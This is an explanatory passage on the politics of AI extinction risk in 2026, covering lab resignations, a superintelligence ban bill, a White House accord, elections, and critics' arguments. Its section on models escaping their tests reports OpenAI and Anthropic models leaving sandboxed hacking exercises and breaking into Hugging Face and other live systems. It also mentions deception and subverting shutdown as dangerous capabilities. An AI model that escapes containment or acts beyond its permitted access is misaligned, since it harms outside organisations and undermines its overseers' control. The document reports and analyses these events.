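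The man had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum that anyone can join, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". The name comes from a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". He used the forum lightly, and the messages show that he was interested in the group but not that the group encouraged him.

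Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". The worry is understandable, since someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone may persuade himself that burning down its headquarters is self-defence. Some advocates have also been careless. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips circulated in which he told podcast listeners that people ought to respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' laboratories. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

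Transformer argued in reply that organised politics gives frightened people a better option than violence. Climate campaigners have described their cause as a matter of survival for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such language reliably produced attackers. Many of the people who cheered the attack on social media seemed uninterested in superintelligence. They were angry with rich technology executives, as others had been with Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive whom a gunman killed in December 2024.

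Neither side can prove much from one suspect whose motives no court had yet examined. A warning of extinction, repeated to millions of people, will plausibly sometimes reach someone ready to act on it violently. The same is true of any warning about a great danger, and Altman has given this one himself. In 2015, as Scher and colleagues note, he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Lehane's complaint is therefore a better argument for careful wording than for silence. Advocates can say that a technology may kill everyone without talking about burning laboratories. They can also explain that an attack would not help, because destroying OpenAI's headquarters would not stop the company, and other companies would carry on even if it did.

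## Autumn 2026: resignations, a bill to ban superintelligence and an election

In late July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two models it was testing had broken into another company's computer systems. By early December a researcher had quit Anthropic in front of a very large online audience, two members of Congress had proposed long prison sentences for building a superintelligence, and Donald Trump had told federal agencies to call all AI "superintelligence". The campaign groups did not organise most of these events, but people and ideas from their network appear in nearly all of them.

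### Models that got out of their tests

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. The models found one and compromised part of the systems that run Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Days after the first disclosure, Anthropic reported that three versions of its Claude model had broken into the live systems of three organisations during similar tests. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a configuration error that gave the Claude models internet access. Meta admitted a similar case.

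At Anthropic and Meta, somebody had left access open by mistake, while OpenAI's models got past a restriction that its engineers thought was secure. Yudkowsky had tried to make people worry about this with his AI box experiments in 2002, although he imagined an AI persuading a human guard to let it out.

Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Their instructions had described the exercise as a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Advocates had long warned about systems that do damage out of indifference while pursuing something else, and these cases fit that warning quite well. They are weaker evidence for the more frightening claim that such systems will seek power, because a model that hacks a company during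 a hacking test may only be trying to pass the test.

Advocates had helped to make this kind of testing routine, though none of them arranged the break-ins. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out its forthcoming Astra model reaching the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The leading companies had begun to write such policies around the time of the Bletchley summit, partly on the advice of Paul Christiano's research centre. Hugging Face might have noticed the intruders anyway, but the public would probably have learned less without the tests and policies.

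### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views, about seventy times as many as the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, though X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen.

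In much of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon tries to explain why people build something they fear. He said many of OpenAI's staff had never really absorbed the danger, while Anthropic's staff understood it but expected everyone else to behave irresponsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He thought no private company should take such a gamble on its own authority. He was hopeful about cooperation and believed warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a pace. But he said preventing a global race might still require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

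Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to cut corners to grow. His resignation is therefore testimony about his colleagues' belief that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", not about misconduct. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its valuation to promote, although outsiders often suspect AI companies of using such talk as advertising. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

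Anthropic also called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow AI development, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay on pacing it. The marchers outside Anthropic's office in March had wanted something similar, but nothing suggests that they persuaded anyone inside. A company risks little by calling for coordination if it expects its rivals to refuse, so the proposal is hard to take as proof that Anthropic has changed its position until the company gives something up for it.

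Coxon does not seem to have acted for any campaign group. If the advocates influenced him, they probably did so through his employers. They had helped both companies early on with money and contacts, and his phrase "self-improving superintelligence" comes from their argument. He could also have reached his view by watching the models improve, and he cited that progress himself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

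Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. This was five days before Coxon resigned, so he cannot have prompted it. They unveiled the legislation itself on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, set out these terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
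- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who break the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve them.
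- The United States would seek international agreements, and use export controls, to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Their definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. The summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this might have covered models already on sale, which the agency would have had to destroy. The bill's press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, narrows this to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

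A regulator could hardly wait for a system to show that it can overthrow the government, so the bill also bans what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty instead limited computing power, which inspectors can measure before training begins. Precursors are closer to the danger, but testers can look for them only once a model exists, and a model that is good at deceiving people may be good at hiding the other precursors. The bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to submit their plans before development starts and get approval before release.

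The bill's central idea plainly comes from the advocates, who had campaigned for a prohibition for a year. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February. On 15 September he spoke at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly, a name that recalls the Future of Life Institute's declaration. That week he and Steve Bannon, who had signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, attended a conference on the subject. The bill goes further than the statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill's ban as permanent.

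It is less clear whether any group drafted part of the text. Sanders also had his own reasons. He had campaigned against billionaires for decades, and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. His office mainly cited the summer's break-ins to justify the ban. Probably the advocates had prompted a sympathetic senator, and the break-ins gave him an occasion to propose the ban.

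Some advocates thought the bill too strong. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited its sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A few employees of the leading companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thought superintelligence might turn out either wonderfully or terribly and nobody should gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, backed it because he thought the present path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill would close down much of both companies' work, whereas the sentence about extinction that their heads had signed in 2023 committed them to nothing.

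The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, but other politicians were also moving to regulate AI. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, had published a plan to do so the day before. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, had just signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Technology executives were meanwhile urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

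### Trump's accord and the new meaning of "super intelligence"

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and proposed a new name for the technology, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". A week later he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House, and two documents came out the same day.

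The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, a definition broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the order in full.

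The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among the guests who did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of checks:

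1. Internal controls during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

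The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not say who the auditors will be or what they must test.

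The accord's wording gives some clues to its origins. The clause on hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. Another clause commits companies to monitoring the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and this use of "alignment" spread from the advocates' circle. FLI asked for independent audits in its 2023 letter and SB 1047 would have required them every year, but banks and public companies have hired outside auditors for much longer. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, under which California's attorney general could have taken them to court. In 2026 they promised a similar check that nobody could enforce. Advocates could welcome this as a small step, though nothing in the four layers would slow the race that Coxon had complained about.

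The change of name helped the advocates even less. From Good onwards, they had used "ultraintelligent" and later "superintelligence" for a future machine far beyond any human. Trump now applied the word to products people used every day and presented it as a prize. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he told his guests. Officials who follow the order cannot easily describe a proposal to ban superintelligence without making it sound like a ban on all AI. When an executive at Meta warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to explain that he was not using the word as the president did, to mean AI. The order does not change statutes, so Sanders and Casar's bill would keep its own definition.

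The advocates had done much to make the word familiar, but Trump's reasons had little to do with them. AI had become unpopular and he wanted it to sound better, and he thought "super is the best word of all". Something similar had happened to "singularity" at the Summits.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins. Super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on candidates from both parties before polling day, according to Common Dreams. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The total combines money with different aims. Leading the Future, the network funded by AI investors and executives, wanted light regulation. Anthropic, which was itself trying to build very powerful AI, provided some of the most important money on the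 side of safety rules. In February it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that industry groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well. It did not think AI had decided many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

These two findings can both be true, because in a year when Democrats win most of the close races, a group that backs mainly Democrats will have a good record even if its adverts persuade nobody. Groups also prefer to back candidates who are going to win anyway. The number of wins is therefore weak evidence of how much either side's money achieved. Close primaries, where the national swing between the parties matters less, would be a better test, as would ballot measures on AI.

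AI money may have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. In a pre-election poll for Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong regulation, most voters in three states said they would think less of a candidate backed by AI money. But voters can say this to a pollster and still vote for their usual party.

Most candidates did not focus on superintelligence. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the main AI issues of the campaign. Advocates had brought some of these complaints into their coalition in the spring, but people would have objected to higher electricity bills anyway.

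Transformer nevertheless thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Sanders promptly asked the new majority, which takes over in January 2027, to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and stop data centre construction. Trump can still refuse to sign a bill. If a law does pass, the election will have helped the advocates a great deal, although their issue did not decide it. Elections in 2024 had hurt them, also for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

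### METR's report

Two days after the vote, the research group METR published findings from four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that AI at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Mother Jones called the findings the most influential new evidence behind that month's alarm.

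The report bears on Good's argument, which depends on whether AI research done by AI gathers speed or runs into diminishing returns. A single measurement showing that research has doubled in speed is compatible with both a steady faster pace and an intelligence explosion. Suppose that a certain amount of progress used to take a year. If research is simply twice as fast, that amount now takes six months, and the same amount again takes another six. In an intelligence explosion, the second step might take three months and the third six weeks, and if the times kept halving, any number of further steps would fit into the original year.

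Outsiders also had trouble checking the measurement because Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it considered useful to competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on Anthropic for access. One of the report's authors also received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Later in the month OpenAI published richer data on its own research and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

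Between these two studies, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, brought its forecasts sharply forward. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AI outdoing top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

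Other warnings followed. Christiano, by now on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought some of the evidence, read naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. These warnings were less independent than they might seem. METR grew out of Christiano's own research centre, Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, and she and Christiano are married. The warnings may all be right, but much of the alarm rests on the same few pieces of evidence, some of which nobody outside Anthropic can inspect.

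The advocates welcomed METR's report, and their network had created METR. But Anthropic caused the acceleration itself, if METR measured it correctly.

### A lawsuit, a warning from Meta and a British prime minister

On 12 November Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those laws usually cover practices such as misleading customers, and a judge may well hesitate to use them to stop an entire industry. Still, the suit used the executives'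 warnings against their companies, although the warnings had done the executives no harm when they made them. Lawyers can quote the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for example, in the same way.

Later in November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude's help. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded with a post warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of an AI that improves itself. He called on the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to make it do so. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further than Wang and called for a pause and a ban. Common Dreams began its report with Wang and mentioned only in passing that marchers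 in London had protested that weekend against extinction from AI.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident reports and independent checks. He did not promise a ban, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted international principles before a British law.

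ControlAI had spent years asking British parliamentarians for binding rules, so Burnham had heard from MPs on his own side that some people cared about the issue. The AI Security Institute, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce, gave his government its own experts on what new models could do. ControlAI, the institute or the news could have influenced him, but there is no documented evidence that any of them shaped the speech. His policies offered the campaigners rather less than they wanted.

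### Insiders, incidents and old ideas

In the autumn of 2025, FLI wrote a statement and recruited famous people to sign it. By the autumn of 2026, company staff and politicians were writing their own statements. They had some advantages over campaigners. An engineer at an AI company has seen models that the public has not, and gives something up by criticising an employer, while a senator can introduce a bill. Reporters no longer needed a campaign group to find someone who would say that AI might kill everyone.

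Some of the insiders are also advocates, so it would be too simple to credit one group instead of the other. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy before he advised governments and joined OpenAI's board. The field-builders of the 2010s had hoped that people they supported early would later hold important jobs inside the companies, and some now did. Wang, by contrast, made his name with a company that labels data for training AI, and his warning seems to have been a reaction to what the models had just done.

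Companies and politicians responded to the summer's break-ins in different ways. Nvidia treated them as a security problem and launched an alliance with Hugging Face, Dell and the security firm CrowdStrike. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. Trump got promises of audits, and Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. The break-ins can explain why they all acted within a few weeks of one another, but not why Sanders chose to prohibit a technology that did not yet exist. His proposal relied on an argument about where such incidents lead, which advocates had been making for 25 years.

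The advocates had made the same argument before the Paris summit in February 2025, when hardly any government wanted to hear it. Much of the change in their reception is probably due to what AI had done in the meantime. But they had also turned from officials to the public and found allies in unions and churches, so the comparison does not establish how Congress would have reacted to the break-ins if the advocates had kept to their old methods.

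## The critics since 2023: distraction, self-interest, ideology and exaggeration

Before 2018 most sceptics argued that superintelligence was too distant to worry about. ChatGPT made that harder to argue, and many critics since then have objected less to the forecast than to the people making it. They say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, serves the companies building AI, or grows out of ugly beliefs about humanity's future. Others still make the older complaint that the danger is exaggerated, and in 2026 they had to defend it while AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

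### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told a human rights conference that the warnings were a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy.

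The critics worry about policy as well as press coverage. Nature's editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. The charge of distraction is most serious when it concerns institutions, because a legislature has a limited number of hearing days and a ministry has few people who understand AI. An official who spends a month on models that might one day escape control has less time for a faulty algorithm that is refusing people benefits now.

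Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction isn't worth discussing, but it doesn't help an official with only one month choose which risk to work on.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the distraction charge premise by premise and found most of it unsupported. One of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but readers can check their evidence. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier models, and Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes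 while vetoing the one on catastrophes. Web searches about AI ethics held steady or rose, and AI ethics groups kept receiving funding.

The last point is weaker than it looks. Interest in AI of every kind was rising fast at the time, so steady funding could still have been a shrinking share of the total. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some real trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

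The best direct test of the distraction claim comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

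Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating. "Not significant" means that, after a correction for the number of tests, chance could easily explain the result.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
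|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. If anything, they slightly raised concern about present harms in the first experiment. Only the drop of 0.42 points looks like distraction, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would normally look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.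 The drop was therefore probably due to chance, though half the people in the experiment that found it were British and the third experiment included no Britons, so nobody has repeated the British half.

This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about present and long-term AI risks at the same time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

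The experiments do not settle whether funders and legislators were distracted. Participants can rate every danger highly, but a minister dividing a budget can give more to one only by giving less to another. The participants also answered after reading a few headlines, whereas officials hear from the same lobbyists and advisers for years. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise point out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

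Funding for work on superintelligence may have taken little money away from AI ethics researchers. The founders of Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, came from a movement better known for funding malaria nets than research on biased algorithms, so it would probably have spent the money on global health or pandemics instead.

The case for distraction is stronger for governments. Britain's AI taskforce studied frontier models, and its money and technical staff could have gone to other work. Congress, however, had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before anyone there mentioned extinction, so the advocates are unlikely to be the cause. No one seems to have tested the claim properly by comparing hearings, budgets and staff time before and after 2023, preferably with a country where officials ignored the warnings.

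A newer version of the charge is aimed at the companies. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger was mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse. The summer's break-ins partly support him. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. This is embarrassing for a company that had prepared for dangerous hacking by its models. But the advocates also ask for better monitoring, and engineers who fear superintelligence have more reason than most to monitor their models closely.

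### Self-interest

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of extinction for two self-interested reasons. One is to advertise, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. The other is to frighten governments into imposing expensive rules that big companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, made the second accusation in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying to capture their own regulators.

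The advocates can be sincere even if the companies are acting out of self-interest. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the situation to the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. On this account, Yudkowsky is a Baptist and the companies are bootleggers.

The charge returned after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, found it bizarre that an industry would tell people that AI is essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate them. He traced this to rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who put great moral weight on the distant future and are found among both AI's developers and those warning about it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*,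 went further and called the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". He thought reporters had assumed that whoever builds a technology best understands its consequences, and so had let technologists set the terms of debate.

This is wrong about where the idea came from, because the industry did not invent it. In 1951 Turing already expected machines to take control, Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky was warning about unfriendly AI by 2003. DeepMind, the oldest of the three companies, was founded in 2010. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book and Hawking's warnings, and finds it strange that Coxon made such an impact by repeating them. That is a better point, because people did listen far more closely when someone from the industry gave the warning.

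There is also evidence that at least one chief executive believed it long before he had anything to sell. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which Amodei, at Princeton in 2007, enthuses to a friend about Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity, 14 years before he founded Anthropic. Émile Torres is one of the advocates' fiercest critics and has no reason to flatter him. LeCun's view of Amodei is now also hard to reconcile with the charge of cynical advertising. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

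But sincerity does not rule out self-interest. Amodei could honestly believe that AI is dangerous, and then find it too easy to believe that the world will be safer if Anthropic builds it first. The second belief is more convenient for him, so it deserves more suspicion than the first.

The companies' lobbying is a better guide than their motives, and it gives a mixed picture:

- In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license developers of powerful AI, which is what Ng's theory predicts. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act.
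- In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although it would have caused particular trouble for Meta, which gave its models away. A company trying to burden its rivals might have been expected to like it.
- In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favours light regulation. He withdrew from a second donation of $25 million in the autumn of 2026, according to the notes to Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

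Apart from the request for licences, this looks like an ordinary industry trying to avoid rules. Anthropic fits the charge better, because it warned more loudly than its rivals, cautiously supported SB 1047 and financed candidates who favour safeguards. By late 2026 Amodei had written a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, which listed five things he wanted in a law and some steps Anthropic had already taken alone (Zvi, *AI #197*). A general slowdown would help a company near the front by making it harder for others to catch up. But it would also stop Anthropic from pulling ahead, so the company's interest is less obvious than critics suppose.

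The advertising theory does not easily explain why companies would publicise dangers that could hurt their business. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a complaint that whistleblowers filed with American regulators in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had made employees sign agreements that stopped them from reporting safety problems. A company that wanted to use fear as publicity would be unlikely to silence the people best placed to spread it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced a federal consumer investigation and calls for a ban. OpenAI also announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, which may impress some investors but leaves the company without a new model to sell.

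The critics have interests too. When LeCun accused other companies of seeking to restrict open models, he worked for the largest company publishing them. He now runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to the language models he says cannot understand the world. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's present problems deserved people's full attention, so a company can use the distraction charge as easily as it can use fear. Nearly everyone in this debate profits from something. Knowing who profits is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

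### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres think the advocates and the companies have more in common than either admits. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (its libertarian branch), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians look forward to the singularity and try to bring it about safely. Modern cosmists hope people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.

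Gebru and Torres trace the movements on the list back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, later led the British Eugenics Society and in 1957 popularised the word "transhumanism". Later transhumanists replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering, brain implants and AI, and mostly left the choice to individuals, but Gebru and Torres argue that these transhumanists kept the ambition to create a superior kind of human and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. They add that the later movements on the list inherited these ideas, along with many of the same members and donors, and saw an AI that could do everything as the means to utopia.

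According to Gebru and Torres, people who fear superintelligence also try to build it because they believe a perfect future depends on it. In their view, giving it up would itself be a disaster, so the right people must build it carefully. Gebru and Torres argue that the attempt harms others, including badly paid data workers and people whom biased systems treat unfairly. They want engineers to build systems with a narrow, definite purpose instead, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do anything.

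Much of the history is accurate. The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence, its founder came from the Extropians' email list, and some of the same donors helped finance DeepMind and Anthropic. Bostrom sent his racist email of 1996, which he has since repudiated, to the same list. Torres also knows the movement from the inside. Torres read Kurzweil in about 2006, was horrified at first, and then became convinced that nothing could stop the technology. Ten years later Torres was working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book.

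The obvious objection is that an idea's origins do not show it to be false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of modern statistics and were committed eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient is still a valid measure. Similarly, if an AI can improve itself and nobody can control its goals, it is dangerous regardless of Julian Huxley's views on eugenics. Dubious origins can still suggest where to look for mistakes, for instance in the assumption that intelligence is the most important thing about a person or a machine.

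Critics who examine the beliefs themselves make a stronger case. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds a similar cluster of beliefs in research on existential risk, made up of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total amount of welfare. He objects to the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's founding essay of 2002, which treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never left this planet would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Most people would find that strange, and the definition's vague phrase about losing humanity's "potential" hides a particular view of what that potential is for.

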